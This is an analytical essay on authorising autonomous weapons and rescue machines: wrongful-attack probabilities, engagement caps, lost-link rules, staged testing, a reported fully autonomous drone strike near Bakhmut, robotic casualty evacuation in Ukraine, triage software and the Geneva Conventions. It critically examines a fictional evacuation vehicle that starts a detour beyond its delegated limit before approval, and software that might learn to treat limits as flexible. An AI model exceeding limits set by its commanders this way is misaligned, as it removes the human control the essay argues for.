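The calculation assumes that the aircraft never covers the same ground twice, that look-alikes are equally common everywhere and throughout the day, that the software's mistakes are independent of each other, and that nothing ends the mission early. It therefore leaves out the colonel's limit of one engagement and assumes that the aircraft does not run out of missiles.

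Few real missions would meet all these assumptions. Mistakes often happen together, for instance when fog makes the software misidentify every vehicle. The average could then stay at 0.2, but more missions would pass without any wrongful attack and a few would have several.

The rate could also be much higher. Jacques plotted rates from 0.001 to 0.1 per km², all above the one assumed here, although his count includes anything a munition attacks by mistake, such as a wreck. At 0.01 per km², a search of 400 km² would produce four false attacks on average and almost certainly at least one. He also stresses that the rate depends on the target and the terrain. A munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer mistakes than one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. Testers therefore can't assume that a rate measured on a desert range holds for farmland.

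Look-alikes are not evenly spread either, so a planner can leave out places where they cluster. If 15 of the 20 are around one market town that takes up 20 km², leaving out the town cuts the expected wrongful attacks from 0.2 to 0.05 and shrinks the search area by only a twentieth.

The colonel could also start with the risk he is prepared to take and work out how large an area, or how long a search, to authorise. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) describes a method in which the mission planner sets a maximum chance of a false attack and the search is then optimised within that limit. If the colonel would accept a 5 per cent chance, then by the figures above he could authorise a search of about 100 km², or two and a half hours.

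He might instead keep the aircraft over its original box for all ten hours, passing the same two look-alikes ten times. If the software classified them independently on each pass, the expected number of wrongful attacks would again be 0.2. If it always classified the same tractor the same way, the number would stay at 0.02. Jacques expects munitions that fly the same path in the same direction to repeat each other's mistakes, and recommends varying their paths and angles of approach. A second look from another direction before firing would be a useful safeguard for the same reason.

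### What a cap changes

A limit of one engagement does little to protect civilian vehicles if no guns are in the area. The chance that the aircraft attacks at least one civilian vehicle during the ten hours is still 18 per cent, because the limit prevents only second and later attacks. The chance of two or more attacks was below 2 per cent even without the limit.

The cap reduces the risk of a mistaken attack further when real targets are present, because the aircraft may use its one attack on a gun before it makes a mistake. Kish and colleagues give formulas for this case. If an average of four guns are scattered over the 400 km², and the software recognises 80 per cent of those the aircraft encounters, the aircraft has a 91 per cent chance of attacking a gun, and its chance of attacking a civilian vehicle falls from 18 per cent to about 6 per cent.

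The protection therefore depends on the colonel's intelligence being right. If the guns left at dawn, the aircraft will search for the full ten hours with only look-alikes to find. A long mission makes this more likely, so the order should also end the search when new information suggests the targets have gone.

The commander can also set stricter criteria for what the software accepts as a target. It will then attack fewer civilian vehicles but miss more guns. In one of Kish and colleagues' examples, a munition searching for one real target meets 25 false ones on average. The setting that gives it the best chance of hitting the real target, 53.5 per cent, also gives it a 32 per cent chance of attacking a false one. Capping the chance of attacking a false target at 20 per cent lowers the chance of hitting the real one only to 48.3 per cent. That looks like a good trade, though a commander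 under shellfire may disagree.

They also worked out how the setting should change during the flight if the only aim is to hit the target. The munition should become steadily less selective about what it attacks, and near the end it should "go for broke", because a munition that lands without attacking has achieved nothing. Varying the setting improved its chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4 per cent over a fixed setting. On a ten-hour search, varying it this way would make the munition least selective when its commander's information is oldest. The colonel should have the setting fixed before launch, and should ask whether the manufacturer's software varies it.

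### What renewed approval changes

Renewed approval can mean that someone approves each engagement, or that someone approves each further hour of searching.

Having an operator approve each engagement reduces the rate of mistakes. If he looks at the image before the aircraft fires and catches nine out of ten wrongful attacks, the ten-hour mission has 0.02 expected wrongful attacks, the same as the one-hour mission. If he catches only half, because he has got used to agreeing with the software, the chance of at least one is still almost 10 per cent.

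Hourly approval keeps the commander's information up to date. Suppose a force has checked that an area is empty of civilians, and that civilians then arrive at random times, one every ten hours on average, and stay. The chance that the area is still clear is 90 per cent after one hour and 37 per cent after ten. If someone checks every hour and renews the authority only when the area is clear, the aircraft never relies on a check more than an hour old, and the chance that the area is clear never falls below 90 per cent.

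The benefit comes entirely from the new check, so if a duty officer presses "renew" every hour without looking at new images, the colonel is still left with 37 per cent at the end of the day. Assuming a constant rate of arrivals is also optimistic, because families flee in groups and traffic peaks in the morning.

Hourly renewal needs a working link, so the order must specify what happens without one. It is safer if the authority to attack lapses unless someone renews it. If it continued until someone cancelled it, nobody could withdraw it from an aircraft whose link was jammed.

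### Devitt's three problems

The colonel could also search the 400 km² by sending ten aircraft for one hour. On the same figures, the expected number of wrongful attacks is still 0.2, but his information would never be more than two hours old. The operators would have a harder time, because they would see a look-alike every three minutes on average, instead of every half-hour with a single aircraft. A limit on engagements also becomes harder to enforce. If each aircraft may attack once, the group may attack ten times, and if jamming stops the aircraft from communicating with each other, they cannot share a smaller allowance.

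Devitt identifies three situations in which people are responsible for machines they cannot properly follow: many machines act at once, a machine acts too fast (such as a system that counters cyberattacks), or a machine acts too slowly (such as an underwater vehicle on long-range surveillance). People's attention wanders from a machine that does very little. When a machine constantly acts faster than they can follow, they feel powerless and may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, for fear of being blamed.

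Devitt's rehearsals in simulation change the pace of the work, whereas research on boredom and inattention mostly recommends better screens or a better division of tasks. Slowing down a fast system lets commanders go through each decision and the probabilities behind it, and speeding up a slow one brings decisions days apart close enough together to compare. Engineers would break a swarm's decision-making into parts and run it at full speed against many different risks. People would study the results and use them to write the swarm's limits.

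A rehearsal of the ten-hour search could skip the empty stretches and show the colonel 20 encounters with look-alikes in perhaps half an hour. He would learn a lot about how the software behaves near a farm. He would probably not see a wrongful attack, because at 0.2 per mission he would have to watch five missions on average to see one. It would be better to let the simulator run thousands of missions unattended and then show him the failures and near misses.

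Simulators also have limits. Devitt describes a wargaming tool that delays messages, corrupts data and adds errors to sensor readings, so that people can practise with bad information. The tool needed more development before anyone could verify it. Even a good simulator contains only the look-alikes that somebody thought to include. If nobody remembered that some combine harvesters run on tracks and have a long unloading pipe, the colonel will not find out in rehearsal how the software reacts to one.

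### Extending a mission in stages

An armed force can combine rehearsal with a gradual extension of what the machine may do. No armed force appears to publish stages for lengthening an autonomous weapon's missions. The American directive comes closest. It requires another senior review after a substantial change to a weapon's missions or surroundings, but it does not define how much further or longer counts as substantial. The stages and numbers in this table are therefore invented. The first stage is the colonel's one-hour mission, in daylight over open country, with up to fifteen minutes out of contact.

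| Stage | The one change | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time | Three hours over the same 40 km² | Clock, navigation and sensors stay within limits on every flight; staff can check the box again each hour |
| 2. Area | Three hours over 120 km² of similar country | About 300 separate encounters with look-alikes and no wrongful choice |
| 3. Contact | Up to 45 minutes without contact | Correct lost-link behaviour in every test, under continuous and intermittent jamming |
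| 4. Surroundings | The same mission over farmland | Another 300 encounters, this time in farmland |

Each stage changes only one condition, so if something goes wrong, staff have a good idea of the cause. A ten-hour mission would need further stages of the first two kinds.

The aircraft can gather much of the evidence without a missile by flying the mission and recording what it would have attacked. Jacques describes similar tests, in which an aircraft carries the munition's sensor over an area to find out what the sensor gets right and wrong.

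The figure of 300 comes from a standard calculation. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5 per cent. A force that sees no failures in about 300 trials can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. If it sees one failure, it needs about 475 trials to make the same claim.

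The claim covers only the conditions of the trials. Three hundred encounters in summer daylight are not evidence about performance in snow or at dusk. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 passes over one parked tractor are closer to a single trial. On the colonel's figures, an aircraft encounters two look-alikes an hour, so stage 2 would take about 150 flying hours, or 50 flights of three hours each.

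Even then, the evidence may be too weak for the mission. A failure rate of 1 per cent produced the 18 per cent chance of a wrongful attack over ten hours. To reduce that chance to 2 per cent, the software would have to fail in only one encounter in a thousand, and the force would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support that claim.

The scheme also needs rules for when to hold and when to withdraw. Holding means staying at the present stage until someone has explained a problem, such as a wrongful choice on an unarmed flight. Withdrawing means going back to the last stage whose evidence is still good. The force should withdraw if the aircraft breaks one of its limits, if it attacks something it should not have, or if the enemy finds a new way to deceive it. The force should also withdraw after a software update, until testers have repeated the relevant trials. Small Wars Journal's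 *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that an update can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week, while military institutions wrote their rules for equipment that stays the same for years.

Trials that change one condition at a time can miss problems that appear only when conditions combine. For instance, a sensor that works in either low sun or dust may fail when both are present. The last trials before each extension should therefore combine the conditions the mission is likely to meet.

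A more serious objection is that a commander whose troops are under fire will not wait for fifty flights. Small Wars Journal expects commanders to start treating the removal of people from decisions as a practical necessity, without waiting for formal approval. Stages cannot prevent that, but they would still show which evidence a commander went without when he skipped one. Whoever allowed him to skip it should have to sign for the decision.

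### When the link fails far from home

In the one-hour mission, the aircraft was never more than a few kilometres from the edge of its box, and going home was a simple instruction. On a longer mission, it is harder to decide what a machine should do if it loses contact. It can return, wait for the link to come back, or continue with or without authority to attack.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main drawback | Best suited to |
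|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Takes the weapon out of the area | The enemy can end the mission by jamming | Short distances and a safe route |
| Wait | The mission can resume if the jamming is brief | Uses fuel, and the enemy may find the machine | Places where the link usually recovers |
| Continue unarmed | Still finds and records targets | The machine and its data may fall into enemy hands | Reconnaissance and long searches |
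| Continue armed | Can complete the attack despite jamming | Nobody can stop a mistake | Distinctive targets, few civilians and a short time |

An aircraft 200 km away needs five hours to return at 40 km/h, so it must reserve half of a ten-hour endurance for the journey back. It will also be carrying a missile for those five hours with nobody in contact, so the instruction to return should include making the weapon safe. Many loitering munitions cannot land and be reused, so the nearest equivalent for them is to ditch or self-destruct at a place the commander chose beforehand.

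Waiting works best if the machine first moves somewhere with better reception. An aircraft can climb, or return to the last point where it had contact. A vessel can stop, but it may then drift into a shipping lane, or an enemy crew may tow it away.

Continuing the mission unarmed is an underrated option when jamming cuts the link. The aircraft keeps looking for the guns and can report where they were when contact returns, so the jamming prevents an attack but the colonel still gets the information. Because the missile remains on board, testers have to confirm that losing the link disables it.

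If the colonel lets the aircraft continue armed, the figures used earlier imply 0.02 more expected wrongful attacks for each further hour. The Department of Defense's directive does not forbid this, provided the weapon finishes within the time and area its commander intended. But the longer the aircraft is out of contact, the more likely the colonel is to have learned something that would have made him stop it.

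A commander can use more than one of the four options. The order could let the aircraft continue armed for fifteen minutes, then unarmed for an hour, and then send it home. It could also depend on the stage of the mission, so that an aircraft that loses contact before reaching the search area turns round at once. Each additional step gives testers more to check and could introduce another ambiguity like the one in the colonel's order.

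### Vessels that stay at sea

Vessels already carry out much longer missions than any the colonel is considering. The Bluebottle, an unarmed surveillance boat made by the Australian company Ocius, runs on sun, wind and wave power, so it need not return to refuel. Even a slow vessel can cover a lot of sea. One that moves at 8 km/h and watches a strip 10 km wide covers 57,600 km² in thirty days.

Nobody can watch an empty sea attentively for thirty days. According to Devitt, the Bluebottle's log leaves out uneventful stretches and highlights changes and ambiguities. A person takes over by remote control when the boat has to avoid a collision or needs other human oversight. She suggests that logs like this should cover events inside the machine, such as a lost sensor or a repair, as well as its encounters with other things.

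This is a sensible way to supervise a long mission, but it depends on the machine recognising that something is worth reporting, and on the message getting through in time for a person to take over and avoid, say, a fishing boat. The Bluebottle's record is therefore good evidence that a machine can stay out for a long time with occasional supervision, but weak evidence that an armed vessel could do the same under jamming.

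Long missions also bring events unrelated to their purpose. Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it passes a stranded boat with people aboard. Helping could reveal its position, but sailing on could cost lives. This could well happen in thirty days at sea, so the commander ought to decide what the vessel should do before it leaves.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

The best-known report of people authorising a lethal attack by specifying only an area is about a short mission. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters went to search a set part of the front line in what he called "Terminator mode".

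Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report based on the interview, reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched entirely to autonomous control. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. Nobody has a recording of the attack itself, but piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

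The claim comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and was speaking at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Glavcom reports that Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy said the ban was why the technology had not gone into wide use, and that officials were talking to companies about possibly relaxing it. An officer from a drone regiment that took no part in the test said his unit always keeps an operator involved.

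If the account is accurate, the mission covered far less distance and time than the colonel's, but its target description was much looser. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The recognition software presumably accepted some kinds of object and ignored others, but he did not describe any rule that would have spared a wounded soldier, one trying to surrender, or a civilian who had stayed behind. The location was nearly the only limit on the attack, so the commander would have needed to be almost certain that everyone there was a lawful target and would remain one until the drones had finished.

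The check afterwards could not show whether that was so, because piloted drones can find a body but cannot show what the person was doing when the quadcopter arrived. For this kind of authorisation, limiting the distance and length of the flight is a poor substitute for describing the target narrowly.

### Whether limits set beforehand amount to control

A commander who sends a weapon out of contact can control it only through limits set beforehand, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether those are enough. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that they can be. He compares an autonomous weapon to a smart thermostat that regulates the temperature in his office. It makes adjustments he does not see, in response to things he did not foresee, but it is still carrying out his decision. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and finds the room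 too cold, Wood is at fault for not thinking of it, even if he could change the setting only in the early morning. He argues that a weapon with well-chosen limits likewise extends its user's will, and that the user stays responsible for what it does.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that this kind of control is an illusion. Once jamming cuts off a drone, people's liability can rest only on what they entered before launch, when they had not seen a particular target. He writes that the operators behind a Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching will probably escape prosecution.

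For short missions in places the commander knows, Wood has the stronger argument. The colonel checked his first box an hour before the search and could picture most of what the aircraft might meet there. The thermostat is a less helpful comparison for a ten-hour mission over 400 km², because its owner knows the room and can expect few surprises. The order would still be just as much the colonel's own decision, but he would have considered far less of what the aircraft would find.

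Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far in calling the control an illusion, at least where someone has calculated the risk. A commander can estimate the risk of a long search before authorising it, and can reduce that risk by shortening the search, leaving out the market town or requiring a second look. If the colonel signs the ten-hour order knowing it carries an 18 per cent chance of a wrongful attack, he has chosen to take that risk, even though he cannot know which vehicle the aircraft would hit.

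## Authorising machines to save lives

The lieutenant's stretcher carrier raises fewer legal problems than her munition because carrying a casualty is not an attack. Ship defence also protects lives, but it does so by firing weapons. The casualty bears most of the risk from the carrier but is also the person it is meant to help, and the lieutenant can often correct it if it takes a wrong turn. Devitt lists robots that find and help trapped miners among the less controversial uses of an advance control directive.

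The best argument for sending a machine is that sometimes nobody else can go, so one that gets through only half the time may still be a wounded soldier's best chance. Censor.NET's *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, which summarises a New York Times story, reports that wounded Ukrainian soldiers wait days for evacuation because drones attack both them and the medics. Western doctrine has long called for care within an hour. Some of the wounded die in their trenches, and others lose limbs that faster treatment could have saved.

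An autonomous carrier used to evacuate the wounded can also cause deaths. It may arrive too late, take a route where the enemy can see it, draw fire on the soldiers it passes, or collect the wrong casualty first. A platoon's only carrier may be away fetching ammunition when someone starts to bleed to death. If a carrier stops in a field with a bleeding man aboard, he may die while it waits.

### A fictional evacuation

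Several of these risks arise in the fictional evacuation that Hepworth and colleagues use as their example of disciplined initiative. A loitering munition has hit an armoured vehicle, and a soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. A medic loads him into the uncrewed vehicle, which starts sending his vital signs to her tablet, and the vehicle offers the commander three routes:

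- straight across open ground, which is fastest but easiest for the enemy to see, and may bring more fire on the rest of the unit;
- off-road under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and a chance that debris blocks the way;
- through steep, narrow terrain, which hides the vehicle best but is slow and could exhaust its energy.

For each route, the commander sees an estimated time and the chances of detection and breakdown. She chooses the wooded route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation from the route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, she requires the vehicle to "notify me with a recommendation".

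Her choice is only partly for the casualty's benefit. He needs a surgeon quickly, but she accepts a slower evacuation partly to protect the soldiers who stay behind. She also uses a machine because a normal evacuation would take people out of the fight. Both reasons are legitimate, but he is unconscious and cannot object, so she has to be honest with herself about how much risk she is adding to his journey for the sake of others.

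### What the commander's order allowed

Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so the vehicle slows down, adding 2 to 3 per cent to the journey. It reports this, and the commander agrees. When it reaches the fallen tree, it starts the 7 per cent detour even though its message to the commander has not got through. Her approval arrives when the vehicle is partway round.

The words "notify me" may have required the vehicle to wait for permission. Notifying someone usually means only telling them, but a recommendation suggests that the other person will decide. Hepworth and colleagues seem to take the stricter view, since they describe the vehicle as seeking guidance and call the detour "originally unapproved". Even if telling the commander was enough, the vehicle set off before it had told her anything, and her order did not cover a lost link. Going ahead was sensible, because waiting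 beside the tree could have delayed the casualty longer than the detour. But it meant setting aside a limit, which the order gave the vehicle no authority to do.

It is also unclear whether the slowdown counts towards the 5 per cent trigger. The trigger applies to deviations from the route, and a vehicle that drives slowly along the planned track has not deviated from it. Yet the story describes the slowdown as "within the UGV's delegation limit", which suggests that it counts. On a 60-minute journey, the trigger is three minutes. The slowdown adds between 1.2 and 1.8 minutes and the detour adds 4.2, so the vehicle exceeds the limit whether or not the slowdown counts. If the detour had added only 4 per cent, or 2.4 minutes, the vehicle would have exceeded the limit only if the slowdown counted.

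A percentage is a poor measure of delay for someone who is bleeding. Five per cent of a one-hour journey is three minutes, but five per cent of a six-hour journey is 18. The medic is better placed to set a deadline, and the commander could then write:

> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY**
>
> Reach the field hospital by 14:30. If you expect to arrive more than three minutes later than planned, counting all delays, send me a recommendation and wait under cover for up to one minute. If I do not answer, take the quickest route that stays under the trees and keep trying to report. Do not cross open ground without my approval.

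A hard case remains when crossing the open ground is the only way to get the man to hospital by 14:30, because the vehicle must still keep to the trees and arrive late. The commander may think that is right, but she should realise that she has chosen that outcome.

### Why approval cannot follow an attack

The vehicle was still driving when the commander's reply arrived, so she could have turned it back. Her approval affected only the rest of the detour. With a munition in its final dive, she would have a few seconds at most to respond, and approval after the impact would have no effect.

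Suppose the lieutenant's munition extended its 400 metres of road by the same 7 per cent. It would search another 28 metres, which might include the bus stop. If it attacked there and she approved afterwards, she would be accepting responsibility for a strike that nobody had judged beforehand. The law requires precautions before and during an attack, and approval afterwards cannot meet that requirement.

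Approving an overrun afterwards also weakens later limits. A commander who sees that a detour has gone well is likely to approve it, even if she would have refused it beforehand. In the story, the vehicle reviews its mission afterwards to improve. If its software counts an approved overrun as a success, it could learn to treat limits as flexible. That may be tolerable in a stretcher carrier, but a weapon must treat the lack of an answer as a refusal.

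### Evacuations by ground robot in Ukraine

The real vehicles that carry Ukrainian casualties are mostly much simpler than the fictional one. People drive them from a distance, by video.

In the best-known rescue, in November 2025, Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion brought a soldier out of a Russian-held settlement 33 days after he was wounded. Haladei (2025), in *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike*, reports that the rescue succeeded on the seventh attempt. According to Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued*, the first six all left robots destroyed or disabled. The seventh robot hit a mine on its way to him, and Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory* reports that it drove 37 km with a damaged wheel. A drone also hit it. Polskie Radio's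 *Ukrainian robot evacuates wounded soldier from Russian-held area after 33 days* (2025) describes the vehicle as remote-controlled.

Few commanders would have sent a human crew seven times. But four of the lost robots belonged to neighbouring units, which then had fewer vehicles for their own wounded.

Other missions went wrong in different ways. Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline* reports that a drone hit a robot carrying a casualty. An armoured capsule saved him from further injury, but soldiers from a neighbouring unit had to fetch him. In UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*, a robot got stuck in mud in an open field until a second one pulled it out. In ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private “Spartak”* (2026), medics talked to the casualty through a speaker in the capsule during a slow drive through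 a minefield. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* describes the rescue of two soldiers near Pokrovsk.

| Rescue | Distance | Duration | Losses and damage | Who drove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One soldier, November 2025 | 64 km | 5 h 58 min | Robots lost in six earlier attempts; mine and drone damage on the seventh | Remote operators |
| One soldier, soon afterwards (Militarnyi) | About 4 km before the hit | 3 h 25 min | Robot damaged, later recovered | Not stated |
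| One soldier, March 2026 (ArmyInform) | Not stated | 5 h 15 min | None reported, despite drone attacks | Not stated |
| One soldier, Kharkiv region (UA.News) | Not stated | Over 6 h | Robot stuck in mud | An operator and a navigator |
| Two soldiers, Pokrovsk sector (Dagens) | Not stated | About 7 h | None reported | Remote operators |

In January 2026 a ground robot helped evacuate another soldier on the 11th attempt, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt* (2026) reports. According to online.ua's *Operation "Tvis". NRK helped medics save the life of a Ukrainian fighter*, the rescuers lost two robots. That article gives the same distance and duration as those reported for the November 2025 rescue, which looks like a copying error.

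More recent reports show how much support one casualty can need. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Russian drone and artillery attacks on robots collecting the wounded. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that a soldier needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 km to safer ground.

The nearest thing to the fictional vehicle appeared in November 2026. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that a robot covered almost 20 km with nobody steering, while its crew watched for mines and drones. The robot followed a track that people had already scanned, which is much easier than finding a new one round a fallen tree. The trip also doesn't show that a casualty could safely travel like this without people watching.

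These reports cannot show how often robotic evacuation works. Most of the details come from the units involved, which have more reason to publicise a rescue than a death on the way. The maker of the Maul, the robot used in the November 2025 rescue, claims it helped save more than 200 people in a year, according to Мілітарі24's *Броньована капсула та швидкість 90 км/год*, a Ukrainian news report. The claim doesn't include the number of attempts. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* counts supply and combat missions together with evacuations. Robots also don't keep everyone out of danger, since soldiers near Pokrovsk have gone into exposed ground to recover broken ones.

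### Letting software decide who goes first

If two soldiers are bleeding and the carrier has room for one stretcher, somebody has to choose between them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment that studies whether people would leave such choices to software. It concentrates on decisions for which even experts may have no single right answer.

DARPA (2023) assigned Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to identify and measure the attributes that guide human decision-makers, Kitware and Parallax to build algorithms that match those attributes, and CACI to run the evaluation. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a score for how closely an algorithm's attributes match those of the person who might rely on it. The evaluation tests whether a closer match makes people more willing to delegate.

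The contractor Kitware claims in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its matched algorithms outperformed baseline models and earned higher trust ratings. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation by McVay from the contractor CACI, reports that alignment predicts trust, and that alignment on several attributes predicts delegation. DARPA originally planned a second phase on mass casualties, but Kitware says the phase that began in April 2025 aims for delegation with people "off the loop" and extends the work to cybersecurity.

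A medic's willingness to delegate to the software is weak evidence that the software should decide, because a medic with bad priorities would presumably trust an algorithm that shared them. Trust ratings also cannot show whether more casualties would survive if the software decided.

Research on triage software shows how much its settings can affect who is treated first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage problems with six adjustable attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert". In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), software set to high moral desert put a person who had tried to stop a thief ahead of the thief, because that person had more "moral merit". An army could not lawfully use that setting, because the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. An enemy soldier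 with a worse wound must therefore be treated before one of the army's own soldiers.

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), which comes from a separate DARPA competition, is more cautious and says such systems should support expert responders without replacing their judgement. That seems right wherever a medic is available. The software could monitor both soldiers' vital signs and warn her if either gets worse, while she decides who travels. McVay lists "emergency back-up" among the possible military uses, and the case for delegation is stronger there because there may otherwise be nobody with medical training to decide.

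### Medical vehicles under the Geneva Conventions

The Geneva Conventions require armies to respect and protect vehicles that carry the wounded. Additional Protocol I defines a medical transport as any means of transport that a party to the conflict assigns exclusively to medical work and keeps under the control of a competent authority. The definition does not mention a driver or a medic, so an uncrewed carrier can qualify. "Control" most naturally means the army's authority over how the vehicle is used, which would continue even if the army lost its communications link to the vehicle. However, the drafters in 1977 were not thinking of a vehicle that nobody could contact.

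A vehicle is protected as a medical transport only while it is assigned exclusively to medical work. An army may assign it for a limited period, but the vehicle must do nothing else until that period ends. The red cross or another recognised emblem signals the protection but does not create it, and the crew must remove or cover the emblem when the vehicle goes back to other work.

The lieutenant could therefore use her vehicle to carry ammunition in the morning and assign it to casualties in the afternoon. A single trip that takes mortar bombs forward and brings wounded men back poses a harder problem. On the way out, the vehicle is a lawful target. On the way back, it may qualify for protection if somebody has properly reassigned it, but an enemy drone pilot may have just watched it deliver ammunition. This problem may become common because one robot can do both jobs. *Ukraine's ground robots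 just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) describes one that can haul 1.5 tonnes or evacuate three casualties. The wounded soldiers keep their own protection whatever the vehicle's status, but that helps them little if the pilot does not know they are aboard.

A medical vehicle loses its protection if its own side uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to harm the enemy. Before attacking it, the enemy must normally give a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply, but it is unclear how anyone would warn a robot. Medical staff may carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and the vehicle may carry a casualty's rifle. A remotely operated machine gun on the roof is much more doubtful, because the exception for defensive weapons was written for medical personnel and there may be none aboard. If video from the vehicle's cameras helps artillery find a target, the enemy can argue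 that the vehicle is taking part in the attack.

In Afghanistan, the US Army's medical helicopters flew with red crosses and no mounted guns, while the US Air Force's rescue helicopters carried machine guns and no red cross. An armed force whose enemy attacks ambulances may well prefer the Air Force's approach, but arming one casualty carrier also gives enemy pilots a reason to suspect all the others.

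Using one vehicle alternately for attack and evacuation is worse still, even if the army changes its markings each time. Using the red cross to get close enough to kill is perfidy, a war crime. A commander who must use one vehicle for both should require a person to remove the weapon and record the change of role, rather than let the software change roles by itself.

### A vessel that finds people in distress

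Commanders are also responsible when their machines fail to act, such as when an autonomous vessel sails past the stranded boat in Devitt's example. The people on the boat are Australian citizens, and helping them might reveal the vessel's position. Devitt asks what consequences the commander might face for inaction, but does not answer.

Under the law of the sea, states must require the master of a ship under their flag to help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost, as far as he can without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. The duty applies regardless of nationality, so the people need not be Australian. It is less clear how the duty applies to a vessel with no master aboard, but if there is no crew to endanger, the commander has less excuse for sailing on. In war, the Second Geneva Convention adds a duty to search for the shipwrecked after each engagement.

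A small surveillance vessel probably cannot take people aboard, but it could report their position, release a life raft or stay nearby as a marker. If it has to remain hidden, it could sail away before transmitting, but at 8 km/h it would take two hours to get 16 km away. People in a drifting boat might well survive that wait, but it could be too long for people in cold water.

The commander's choice among these orders should depend on the mission. Keeping silent may protect hundreds of people if the vessel is tracking a submarine that threatens a troopship, but may protect only the vessel on a routine patrol. The safer default is to report people in distress at once, unless a commander has given written reasons for silence and an expiry time. An enemy could fake a distress call to find the vessel, but only a machine would be lost.

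Following the instruction also depends on what the vessel can recognise. Software trained to find ships may miss a raft or a person in the water, so testers should include both in trials before a commander relies on the vessel to help.

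## Supervising the mission while it runs

While the colonel's aircraft searches for guns, an operator at brigade headquarters watches its video and can call it off. He can prevent a bad attack only if he can see the aircraft's state, recognises that it is no longer following the order, and decides in time, and if the aircraft then carries out his command. Any one of these can fail even when the others work.

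When a link stalls, the supervisor's screen can keep displaying the last image it received, so it should show how old its information is. It should also show which mode the aircraft is in, because the same command can have different effects in different modes.

He needs to see the order's limits to recognise a departure from it. The colonel forbade an attack if anyone is between 20 and 150 metres from the gun. Few people can judge 150 metres on video from a tilted camera, so the software should draw circles at both distances on the image.

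The order names the operator among those who may cancel it, so that he doesn't lose time wondering whether he is allowed to act when he sees the problem. The aircraft must then receive his command and carry it out, which it can't do if jamming blocks the signal or the missile has already been launched.

If each of the four works 95 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, the operator will stop only 81 per cent of the bad attacks. Making one of the four perfect raises that to 86 per cent. In practice they often fail together, because the jamming that freezes the operator's picture also blocks his command.

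NATO researchers Boardman and McNeish use a similar list in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. They describe six dimensions of human control, all matters of degree: freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. Prediction is a useful addition because an operator who expects trouble near a farm can act before the aircraft does anything wrong.

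### Twelve seconds to impact

Suppose a munition begins its dive 12 seconds before impact. The link adds 2 seconds of delay, and the operator needs 8 seconds to understand what he sees and decide to stop the attack. That leaves 2 seconds for the munition to turn away. At 50 metres a second, it is 100 metres from the target when the command arrives, which may be too close to avoid hitting people near the target.

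The 2 seconds of delay have to cover both sending the picture to the operator and sending the command back. If each direction takes 2 seconds, no time remains.

Eight seconds is also an average. If the operator's decision times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, he will take more than 10 seconds about one time in four, and his command will then arrive after the impact.

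Warning the supervisor earlier would help more than training him to decide faster. If the munition alerts him when it selects a target and then circles for 20 seconds before diving, he has 22 seconds to spare instead of 2. During the delay, however, the target may drive away or its crew may shoot the munition down.

### How many machines one person can supervise

An operator supervising several vehicles may be busy with one when another needs attention. If each vehicle sends five requests an hour and each request takes two minutes, one vehicle takes up ten minutes of the operator's hour, three take up half of it, and six take up all of it.

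He will be in difficulty well before the sixth vehicle, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, he handles them in order, and the time each one takes varies randomly around the two-minute average. The mean wait is then two minutes multiplied by the fraction of time he is busy and divided by the fraction he is free.

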